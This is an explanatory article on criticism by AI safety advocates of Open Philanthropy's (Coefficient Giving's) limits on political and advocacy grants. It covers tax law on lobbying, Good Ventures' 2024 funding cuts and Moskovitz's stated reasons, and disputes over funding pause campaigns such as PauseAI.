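# Criticism from AI safety advocates of Open Philanthropy's limits on advocacy and political grants

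## Who is Open Philanthropy, and what political work can a foundation pay for?

Open Philanthropy is an American philanthropic adviser and grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began supporting work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence in 2015, when few other philanthropists did, and became the largest philanthropic funder in that field. Most of its money comes from the couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Since about 2023, some people in the AI safety community who share its worry about AI have criticized its caution about politics. This community is a loose network that overlaps with effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The critics complain that Open Philanthropy avoided campaigns to pause AI development, groups that confront AI companies, conservative policy groups and lobbying for strong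 laws.

Assessing each complaint first requires knowing whether Open Philanthropy was unable to pay for the work or chose not to. That depends on who makes its decisions and what American tax law allows them to do.

### The couple, the foundation and the adviser

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Tuna, his wife, left a reporting job at *The Wall Street Journal* to work on philanthropy, and the couple started the Good Ventures foundation in 2011, according to the entry *Coefficient Giving* in Kris Yotam's wiki. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), the university's center on philanthropy, Tuna explained that they set up a separate project with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, instead of building the usual foundation staff, and that they always meant its research to serve other donors too. That project became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent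 of GiveWell since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. It attributed the change to its growing work for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also turned its program areas into funds that outsiders can contribute to, but kept its mission and its partnership with Good Ventures.

A program officer, the staff member responsible for a field, investigates a possible grantee, and a colleague then has to approve the grant. By 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, as the head of the AI program wrote in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Open Philanthropy then recommends the grant to a separate legal entity, which pays it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, this is usually the Good Ventures Foundation,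 but it can be a donor-advised fund (a donor's account at a sponsoring charity) or one of two affiliates. These are Open Philanthropy Advisors, a public charity that houses funds with several donors, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, discussed below. For example, Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $423,500 for AI policy work at that think tank and that Good Ventures made the award in July 2024.

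Tuna and Moskovitz, who fund the grants, also help govern the organization that recommends them. Tuna chairs its board and Moskovitz is a member, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Siviq's *Cari Tuna*, a compilation of tax filings, also lists her as president of the Good Ventures Foundation. The couple's influence over individual grants has varied. In a review Open Philanthropy published in 2024, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled that in the earliest days approval meant an email to Tuna. Staff later made more decisions on their own, but he expected some of those decisions to reflect the couple's input again. He added that his organization does "not ultimately control the distribution of Cari and Dustin's personal resources."

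The donors can therefore decline grants that the staff like, and Open Philanthropy has conceded that they do. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes "outstanding opportunities that they opt not to pursue," which the organization then offers to other donors. A rejected applicant may be unable to tell whether a program officer, a manager or the donors said no. This uncertainty complicates several of the later disputes, including one over Good Ventures' withdrawal from a number of grant areas in 2024.

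### How much money

Good Ventures reports that in 2023 it funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, including $155 million through GiveWell's programs. Grants in areas the foundation chose itself came to about $4 million. Other donors have become more important since, supplying about 15 percent of the money in 2024, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). The total passed $1 billion in 2025, with over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). By September 2026 the organization was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

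Coefficient Giving is spending a growing share of its money on AI. It committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. Based on the totals above, AI received roughly a third of its giving in 2025 and would receive about half in 2026. The organization says these sums cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people), but doesn't mention policy grants, so it is unclear from these figures how much went to the kind of work in dispute. The public grants database is also incomplete because, as Berger acknowledged, it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures.

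Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety. It also estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the AI safety total for 2024, which implies an AI safety total of roughly $450–750 million. Its own $168 million would then be between a fifth and a little over a third of the field, before adding any policy grants that the figure omits. The estimate is rough, so I would not rely on the exact fraction. The funder's weight in policy work alone may also be quite different from its share of the whole field.

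The other funders are smaller or work differently:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.
- The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. It organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants to individuals and new projects.
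- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds of its own. It directed over $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.
- Manifund is a website where people post proposals in public and donors, some of them spending budgets that others have entrusted to them, choose what to back.

Open Philanthropy has supported some of these funders. It gave Longview early operating support and made several grants to the Future of Life Institute between 2015 and 2018.

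### What the funder wanted from AI policy

Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, set out its early thinking in a 2020 post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which explains much of what followed. By AI governance he meant the norms, laws, politics and institutions that shape how AI affects society. He was interested in "transformative" AI, which he defined as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

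He did not know what to ask for. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might raise it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. He called this doubt about whether success would help or harm "sign uncertainty." A footnote gives an example. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, or $25,000 a unit. If the chance of doing nothing is instead 40 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 20 units and the cost doubles to $50,000 a unit. A funder that accepts many failures can still reject a grant that might do harm.

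Muehlhauser favored research into which goals were worth pursuing, training for promising people, and advice to governments and companies. He also included advocacy, but only for goals that Open Philanthropy had come to think would help, and he had no concrete list of those goals. Most of the 37 grants he listed went to universities, think tanks and other research bodies.

By 2025 the funder was willing to name some policies. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Emily Oehlsen, the organization's president, divided the work into "visibility" into what AI systems can do, "safeguards" against the worst outcomes, and "capacity," meaning people and institutions. The policy efforts they found valuable included California's SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill, both of which would require large developers to adopt certain safety and security practices, though they noted that they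 had not funded every effort they listed. They required the work to stay bipartisan and regulation to be proportionate to the risk, and were typically skeptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. A pause campaign or a strict licensing bill could fail either condition even if funding it were legal.

### What tax law allows

American tax law treats political spending differently depending on the type of organization. A 501(c)(3) charity can receive tax-deductible gifts, but in exchange the Internal Revenue Code forbids it to take any part in a campaign for or against a candidate for public office. It may lobby, as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities. Lobbying here means asking legislators to support or oppose specific legislation, urging the public to ask them, or asking voters to back or reject a ballot measure. Briefing a senator's staff on the dangers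 of AI in general or pressing a federal agency over a regulation does not count.

Since "substantial" is vague, most charities can choose a numerical test instead, under section 501(h) of the Code. A charity's yearly lobbying limit is then 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. It can spend no more than a quarter of that limit on appeals to the general public.

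Private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company, face a stricter rule. The Good Ventures Foundation files its tax returns as a private foundation. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes a private foundation's lobbying spending at 20 percent, and at a further 100 percent if the foundation does not correct the expenditure. Foundations treat this tax as a ban on lobbying.

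The ban has a large gap, however, because it applies only to money earmarked for lobbying. Treasury regulations let a foundation give a public charity general support, which the charity can use for any of its work, as long as the two have no agreement that the money will pay for lobbying. The charity may then lobby within its own legal limit. A foundation can also fund a specific project, up to the amount of the project's non-lobbying budget.

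Groups that exist mainly to change laws usually organize as 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organizations. A (c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, and may support candidates if that is not its primary activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. A private foundation can give to a (c)(4) only for charitable work, under close supervision and with an agreement that rules out lobbying.

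| Who pays | Charitable deduction for the donor | Lobbying | Candidate campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | None in practice, but general support to charities that lobby is lawful | Forbidden |
| Public charity, (c)(3) | Yes | Limited | Forbidden |
| Social welfare group, (c)(4) | No | Unlimited | Some |
| Individual | None for political gifts | Unlimited | Allowed under election law |

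Suppose a foundation wants Congress to pass a bill requiring a license to train the largest AI models, and a public charity with a $2 million budget supports the bill. If the charity has opted for the numerical test, it may spend $250,000 a year on lobbying, at most $62,500 of it on public appeals. The foundation can lawfully give the charity $500,000 in general support, knowing that it lobbies. Or it can fund only the charity's licensing project. If that project costs $400,000, of which $150,000 is lobbying, the foundation can give up to the remaining $250,000. It can also pay a think tank to study licensing. The study may conclude that Congress should pass the bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly and does not tell readers to contact their representatives.

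The foundation cannot hire a lobbyist for the bill or pay a (c)(4) to campaign for it. Donors who want to fund that work must use money they have not already put into the foundation, either by giving it personally or through a (c)(4) of their own.

### The donors' political vehicles

Moskovitz and Tuna have such a vehicle, and had it before any of the disputes over AI began. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund is a (c)(4) that dates from 2016, according to InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile by a right-leaning watchdog. Tuna is its president. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* put its revenue at $83.2 million and its expenses at $58.6 million in 2024, across all causes. (After the renaming it became the Coefficient Giving Action Fund.)

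Open Philanthropy supported legislative work in other fields. It recommended $2 million, paid by a 501(c)(4), for a criminal justice group's "legislative and ballot advocacy, and lobbying efforts." By its own account, it was also a major supporter of the ballot initiative behind California's Proposition 12, a farm animal welfare law.

It has also backed advocacy on AI. The 2024 grant to the Foundation for American Innovation was for "policy research and advocacy intended to improve AI safety," though a private foundation could not lawfully have earmarked the money for lobbying. Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that promotes AI-related issues and does policy research and education.

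The donors have their own (c)(4), so tax law alone cannot explain a refusal to support an AI lobbying group. Tax law does make that support more expensive, because the couple get no deduction for it and cannot use money they have already given to their foundation. This gives them a reason to prefer research and education when those look as useful as lobbying, but the decision is still up to them and their advisers.

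They have used this freedom in partisan politics too. In September 2016 Moskovitz announced that he and Tuna would give $20 million to help Democrats in that year's elections, which Good Ventures could not lawfully have done. The organization's own presence in Washington is more recent. According to Legis1, the Action Fund filed two lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, each disclosing $110,000 in spending with the firm Kyle House Group. Legis1 found no subject stated in either report. Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to oversee its US AI policy work and government relations.

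## What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024, and what reasons did it give?

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding a "handful of sub-causes" within the fields it supported and, by default, would not expand into new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole program, and it planned to keep increasing its giving in its existing areas. Based on the $575 million it funded through Open Philanthropy in 2023, the cut would come to less than $29 million a year.

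Good Ventures said it had added too many focus areas while working up to a "spend-down" rate of giving, a pace that uses up a fortune instead of preserving it. Each addition took time and energy from its leaders that its plans had not allowed for. It now wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders felt "more bought in" on. It said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It acknowledged that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded, and hoped other donors would fund some of them.

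Good Ventures did not publicly name the sub-causes. According to the opening post of *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion from later in 2024, it had told the immediately affected grantees privately, but months later neither it nor Open Philanthropy had published a list. Moskovitz withheld the details deliberately, writing on the same forum that critics treated any additional information as something more to attack, so he would "choose to be less legible instead." He later clarified that he meant effective altruists who wanted to argue over where he had drawn the lines.

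### What Open Philanthropy added

Berger posted the announcement on the forum. In his comments, he apologized to the grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it better. He called the change "a real update" but said that Open Philanthropy remained closely aligned with Good Ventures, which did not plan to leave any overall focus area in the near term. One example he gave of what Good Ventures would not fund was research into whether "digital minds," meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests, could matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring that field.

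He then wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk," especially for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI. Open Philanthropy would therefore speed up its plans to advise other donors. In the meantime, it would set a higher bar for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited time and attention.

Oliver Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy had helped to create this dependence. Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, criticized the decision at greater length than anyone else in the thread. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund two projects he had worked on to diversify funding, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, and had discouraged him from working on them. Moskovitz told him he was sorry to hear it and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time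 and energy the field had recently lost. He had thought a second large source of money was arriving when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, began to fund the same causes.

Another commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective. Berger called the question complicated, saying that staff had always needed approval for their grants and would now face somewhat more constraints. He confirmed that Good Ventures had made this decision itself, without deferring to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits. Habryka predicted that staff, if surveyed, would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and said that "huge" was a judgment call.

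A pseudonymous commenter, citing unnamed sources, suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to drop these areas. The commenter said staff had heard that the work was over, not that they should find other donors for it. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was still open to funding the dropped areas if a new donor wanted to work with it on them. He did not address the suspicion about his colleagues, which remains hearsay.

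The decision also changed what outsiders could infer from a refusal. Habryka and Luke Muehlhauser discussed this later in 2024 in *lukeprog's quick takes*, named for Muehlhauser's forum username. Habryka wrote that Good Ventures had historically rejected almost none of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so people could say "OP is funding X" without specifying which organization they meant. He argued that the phrase misled applicants now that the donors had their own views about whole areas. Muehlhauser agreed and said his team was already trying to stop using it. But he denied that the lack of a recommendation had ever shown that most staff thought poorly of a grant, because staff often disagreed and never decided by majority vote.

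### What Good Ventures dropped

Any list of what Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 has to rely on people who lost funding and on scattered remarks by the funder, and the evidence is much better for some entries than for others.

| Area | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Good Ventures declined to enter the field | Berger named it in June 2024 |
| Farmed invertebrates and wild animals | Good Ventures ended its support | Several grantees reported it, and Moskovitz discussed insects as an example |
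| Parts of the rationality community, including Lightcone | Good Ventures stopped supporting them | Habryka reported it, and Moskovitz said he no longer wanted responsibility for that community |
| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy | Good Ventures said it was not the right funder | Muehlhauser confirmed it in late 2024 |
| Macrostrategy and futurism | Good Ventures apparently limited what it would consider | An inference from Berger's update in October 2025 |
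| Community-building for high-school students | Open Philanthropy stopped funding it | The head of one program, Leaf, reported it as an Open Philanthropy policy |
| Gene editing | Possibly dropped | One commenter listed it without giving a source |

The rationality community, centered on LessWrong, tries to improve human reasoning and overlaps heavily with the AI safety community. Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale developments matter most for humanity's long-term future.

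Animal welfare groups gave the fullest accounts of the cuts. A member of the research organization Rethink Priorities said Good Ventures had stopped funding farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and that grants in these two areas had supported much of the organization's work over the previous 18 months. The same person thought Rethink Priorities had also lost significant funding for digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. The Arthropoda Foundation, which supports research on insect sentience and welfare, said Open Philanthropy had funded several scientists in that field and that the foundation had not yet replaced all the money.

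These accounts also show how different the cut looked from the other end. The Shrimp Welfare Project said that Open Philanthropy supplied 80 to 90 percent of its funding, under a grant due to finish at the end of 2025. A change that affected under 5 percent of Good Ventures' budget could therefore remove most of a grantee's. (Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fill this particular gap through 2026.)

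Some of Lightcone's losses came before the June decision. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had refused, in response to a request about 14 months earlier, to fund any Lightcone project except LessWrong. After the announcement, he concluded from an email and some secondhand reports that Open Philanthropy could not recommend any grants to Lightcone.

The date of the limit on conservative policy work is unclear, and it may have been part of the June decision or a separate one. Muehlhauser wrote after the November 2024 election that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He described the boundaries as fuzzy and said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. The number of groups affected is also disputed.

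### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz explained himself in a long exchange under Berger's post. He has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous. The thread also contains other people's anonymous comments, as the hosts of a podcast about the dispute, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, point out in their forum notes. But several participants answered him by name or quoted him, and their replies identify the comments in which he gave his main reasons.

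He began by saying that capital had felt almost infinite while the couple were expanding, and they had assumed their other resources were too. But energy, attention, stress and political influence were all "more finite than capital." He spent some energy on nearly every cause area, and found this harder where he lacked conviction. On this account, a small grant in an unfamiliar field can require as much reading, explaining and defending as a large one in a field he already cares about.

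He gave insect welfare as an example of an area where he lacked conviction. Each insect grant used resources that might have gone to chickens, cows or pigs. He thought someone might eventually convince him, but he had been considering the question for a long time and preferred that a donor who felt strongly about insects take over. The sums were small but kept growing, as did the number of similar areas. He said he had deferred to others for a really long time, until it became too much.

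By conviction, Moskovitz seems to have meant something closer to a willingness to stand behind the work himself than a belief that it was valuable. When Habryka guessed that Good Ventures was citing limited capacity because the couple did not think the dropped areas had value, Moskovitz replied that he generally believed they were all valuable, at least in expectation. He also counted digital minds within "the circle of moral concern."

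He was also concerned about the wider movement. He argued that research on digital minds encouraged people to think that worries about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He thought that effective altruism had become less attractive to other funders as it expanded, and that the two trends were related.

Several people in the thread challenged this. One pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press for effective altruism had concerned FTX and work on extinction risk from AI. Good Ventures was keeping the AI work, and the areas it dropped had attracted almost no bad press. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be a lot of negative attention, but thought that doing less would reduce it. Habryka argued that cutting unusual work would lose the movement support, because such work had attracted donors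 such as Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Moskovitz found that claim counterintuitive, and neither offered evidence that could settle it. Another commenter partly supported Moskovitz. He said his well-educated friends found it strange to spend money on the welfare of future machines, and that a hostile journalist could easily write a critical article about it.

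Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that Moskovitz's wish for more funders may conflict with his wish for the movement to avoid damaging associations. One participant pointed out that new funders may be less careful than he is, and the rapid flow of FTX money had paid for several things that looked bad. More donors would spread the risks of a controversial project, but they would also make it harder for anyone to prevent one. Moskovitz replied that spreading risk across funders sometimes reduces some kinds of it.

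Politics was his example of a burden he was willing to bear. In the comment clarifying what he had meant by attacks, he described his anxiety about possible retribution for the couple's national political work during the 2024 election year. He called this work a stressful "side hustle" and had hoped it would not recur, but he kept doing it because he had conviction about it, unlike insect welfare. He did not say that fear of retribution led him to drop any particular area, although it presumably left him less energy for the areas he doubted. A participant in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* suspected that he was avoiding grants that might reduce his influence with leading Democrats. This guess goes beyond anything he wrote about the cuts.

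His last reason was that he felt responsible for what his money supported. He did not want to learn that someone he loathed had been speaking from a platform he had paid for. A commenter proposed giving a large lump sum to a legally independent grantmaker, which would spend it at its own pace, so that Good Ventures could say it did not control the decisions. Moskovitz answered that he had once suggested this himself, and that his team had correctly told him critics would not accept it.

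Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco. In 2019 Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later, in unrelated work, supported Chesa Boudin, the city's progressive district attorney, whom voters recalled in 2022. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but he said he was still widely reviled in the city for supporting him, and that a public statement setting out the facts helped only a little. He drew a similar lesson from FTX, where the existence of another foundation had not protected him because outsiders took him for a follower of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

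Combining these reasons, he wrote that Good Ventures had pulled back where "low conviction" coincided with the "highest pain potential." This explains why he could keep funding controversial political work and much of AI safety while ending support for a small amount of insect research.

### Was it all about reputation?

Many readers summarized these reasons as public relations, and Moskovitz objected. The summary came from an early exchange in which Habryka guessed that the couple cared about things that hurt their public reputation, "or are generally 'weird'" in ways that might bring them more costs. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right. He later explained that he had agreed because he took the words after "or" to mean costs beyond reputation. When people kept citing his reply as an admission that he was managing his image, he withdrew it, complained that they were ignoring his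 other comments, and asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing. Habryka responded that he had not meant only reputation either.

In Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his view, a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to send a representative but supplied a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

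In the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one commenter objected that Habryka's account was an oversimplification that Moskovitz had already rejected. Habryka thought Moskovitz had been frustrated with particular misreadings but had broadly confirmed the account. Another participant suggested that Moskovitz cared less about reputation itself than about the benefits of a good one, such as political influence and freedom from constant arguments.

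Moskovitz's comments support part of each position. Reputation clearly mattered, since the Boudin and FTX examples are both about what other people thought of him. But a donor could dislike paying for a speaker he loathed, or lack the time to understand insect research, even if nobody criticized him. Habryka's narrower point about exceptions has some support from Berger, who had written that grants likely to take up Good Ventures' attention would face a higher bar. But the point still rests on Habryka's account, and nobody has published an example of a safe grant that failed only because staff could not explain it to the donors.

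### Blacklist or "broad strokes"?

Habryka's most serious charge was that Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" among people who shared its aims, rather than exiting certain sub-causes as it had announced. He cited Lightcone, which apparently could not receive a grant even though it worked on AI safety, a stated priority of Good Ventures, and ran a site that served thousands of people in the field. He wanted Open Philanthropy to judge each project by its effect on AI risk, whatever community it came from.

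Moskovitz wrote that "broad strokes" were necessary to reduce the areas that were causing trouble, and he did not claim to have excluded each project on its merits. Good Ventures had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem," but he could not connect his impressions at the time of a grant with what happened afterward. He could not know all the grantees, had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust by default, and did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either. He would rather leave potentially valuable work unfunded than remain responsible for the rationality community, even if supporting it seemed beneficial on balance.

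He objected specifically to the community's habit of "decoupling," or judging a claim separately from the speaker's other views. He thought this had become a kind of purity test that brought in people with fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both contrarian and true. Habryka answered that being willing to hear someone on one subject is different from welcoming them into the community, which he considered very selective about whom it respects.

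To illustrate the difference between the two kinds of line, suppose a nonprofit with a $1 million budget spends $700,000 training AI safety researchers, which Good Ventures supports, and $300,000 studying whether AI systems could suffer, which Good Ventures declined to fund in 2024.

- If Good Ventures has left a sub-cause, it can pay for the training and refuse the study. The nonprofit loses at most $300,000.
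- If Good Ventures excludes organizations because of their associations, it refuses the whole $1 million. The quality of the training makes no difference.

If the nonprofit dropped its study of digital minds but rented its building to a conference with a speaker Moskovitz finds repugnant, Good Ventures' exit from digital minds would not affect it. A rule about associations could still cost it all its Good Ventures funding.

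The broader rule can be defended on practical grounds. Money is interchangeable, so a $700,000 grant for training can free the nonprofit's other donations for the study. Opponents of the study will also name Good Ventures as a funder of the organization, as happened over Boudin. A donor who feels responsible for everything a grantee does gains little from restricting the grant to one project. But the rule penalizes good work for reasons unrelated to its quality, and applicants cannot easily predict which associations will count against them.

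Different grantees seem to have experienced different rules. Rethink Priorities described losing money for particular subjects, which fits an exit from sub-causes. Habryka's description of Lightcone fits an exclusion by association, which Moskovitz largely conceded when he said he no longer wanted responsibility for "that community." Good Ventures said the grants it was ending made up under 5 percent of its grantmaking and under 10 percent of any area. Those figures do not help to distinguish the two explanations, because they leave out future applicants whom an informal rule would turn away.

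By the end of the exchange, the two men disagreed more about whether the change was wise than about what had happened. Moskovitz had taken the word "blacklist" as an accusation that he had lied about the change. Habryka denied meaning that and called Moskovitz's summary reasonable, but he still thought Berger's post should have been clearer that the new policy worked partly as a blacklist.

### The partial reversal of October 2025

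On October 1, 2025, Berger wrote in an update under his original post that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism. Good Ventures would judge these other recommendations case by case for now, and Berger hoped to publish clearer limits later. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided where the digital minds work would fit or whether to invite applications from the public.

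Berger gave no reason for the change. He did not mention farmed invertebrates, wild animals or the rationality community, so nothing in the update suggests that Good Ventures had reconsidered those. The wording on conservative policy groups was also cautious. Being open to a "wider range" of grants implies that Good Ventures had already been considering some and would still rule out others.

Berger did not think "any of this is a huge update" in practice. Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors and expected to find money for the most promising opportunities whether or not they suited Good Ventures. That expectation is more plausible for 2025 than for 2024, because by 2025 other donors were supplying a larger share of the money. It also concerns Open Philanthropy's overall capacity, so it would do little to reassure an applicant whose field still had only one likely donor.

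Two weeks later, Open Philanthropy renamed its program on risks from advanced AI "Navigating Transformative AI" (*AI Program Update*, 2025). It wanted the name to cover the full scope of its work and correct misconceptions about it, although the vast majority of the grants still aimed to reduce catastrophic risks. The new name is broad enough to include subjects such as digital minds, but the change did not commit Good Ventures to funding them.

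In its November newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) directed readers to an essay by Berger and Liz Givens, its director of partnerships, on why AI safety and security needed more philanthropic money. The essay acknowledged outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures still chose not to pursue.

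## Did Open Philanthropy avoid pause campaigns and groups that confront AI companies?

Grantees did not report losing funding for pause advocacy in 2024, probably because Open Philanthropy had never taken it up. Critics had complained about this since 2023, and many also believed that the funder avoided groups that publicly attack AI companies. Its staff have been fairly open about their doubts over a pause, but they reject the idea that their grantees cannot criticize companies. The second complaint therefore depends much more on what people believe about the funder's motives.

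The best-known campaign for a pause is PauseAI. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, published in *Fortune*, that Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023 and that it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It took its name from the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, and the institute is now its largest single funder. PauseAI US, a separate organization with a small paid staff, stages protests, lobbies Congress and gets volunteers to write to their representatives. Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, leads it.

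### What Elmore says happened in 2023

Elmore spent a decade as a leader in effective altruism, organizing at Harvard and working at Rethink Priorities, and says she had to quit her job to work on a pause. In a forum post in late 2025, she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons they wouldn't explore Pause as a policy or advocacy" two years earlier. She now believed the real reason was to serve the interests of Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as unusually careful about safety. She said Open Philanthropy had lied to her and tried to make her feel stupid so that she would drop the subject.

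Elmore's post is a firsthand account, so it is good evidence that the funder declined to look into a pause and gave her reasons she found unconvincing. She did not repeat those reasons or name the person who gave them, so readers cannot judge whether they were nonsensical. She also did not say whether she had asked for a grant.

Elmore's claim about Anthropic is an inference. People who share her suspicion cite the funder's personal and financial ties to AI companies, but she described no statement by anyone that connected those ties to her case. In 2020 Muehlhauser had worried that regulation might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. If his colleagues still believed this in 2023, they could have turned Elmore down whatever they thought of Anthropic. A commenter on her post pointed out that a funder that rejects a group may strongly oppose it, or may think it falls just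 short of its bar for funding.

Another forum user had heard from a few people that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate publicly for AI safety policies, out of concern for Anthropic. The user asked whether anyone had specific cases, so this is hearsay and no firmer than Elmore's inference. Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that the companies building the most capable AI systems were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and that their precautions were inadequate. This counts against Elmore's explanation, though not decisively, since other leaders and the donors also influenced what received funding.

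### The case for paying for a pause campaign

In November 2024, Michael Dickens, a longtime effective altruist donor, made a detailed case for pause advocacy while explaining why he was giving $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 to PauseAI's global organization. He thought Open Philanthropy had bad judgment on AI policy and, as a rule of thumb, preferred not to fund anything it had funded.

He doubted that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, would be finished before dangerous systems arrived. He argued that government regulation could give researchers more time, that the public seemed to want it, and that few donors were paying to organize that support.

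Dickens built a rough model to compare research with policy. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Extra research money changes the outcome only if total spending is close to the amount needed, just as a vote matters only in a tie. If he had been sure of both guesses, a donation to research would have been worth almost nothing. But he was very unsure of both, so the plausible ranges overlapped and a donation had some chance of making the difference.

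With Dickens's inputs, his model estimated that policy was about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. Research was more cost-effective if researchers had close to an even chance of succeeding without government intervention. Dickens said that his numbers were made up and that he had chosen policy before building the model. The model is still useful because it shows that the result depends most on how likely researchers are to succeed without that intervention.

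Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, instead suspected that the outcome of alignment would depend on how much work the leading companies put into it during the period of fastest progress, when they could assign thousands of copies of their own models to the research. He imagined OpenAI's executives meeting to decide whether alignment should get 10 or 20 percent of those copies. If activists had by then convinced the executives that alignment was the cause of people who hated them, Alexander was not sure that even five laws like SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would make up for that. He preferred activism that achieved a lot relative to the company goodwill it used up, and preparation for a pause campaign later, when the danger would be more obvious.

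Dickens said this had made him more uncertain, but he thought it assumed that alignment was basically easy, progress would be gradual, and company leaders were open to persuasion. He did not expect pause protests to work either, and was choosing "whichever bad plan seems the least bad."

Dickens also argued that governments can slow AI down, because few companies make the specialized chips it needs. He thought controls as strict as those on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, would be enough to monitor and slow the hardware. China might not stop, but he thought a treaty could probably prevent an arms race, since treaties had worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. He called his own reading of China's intentions amateurish.

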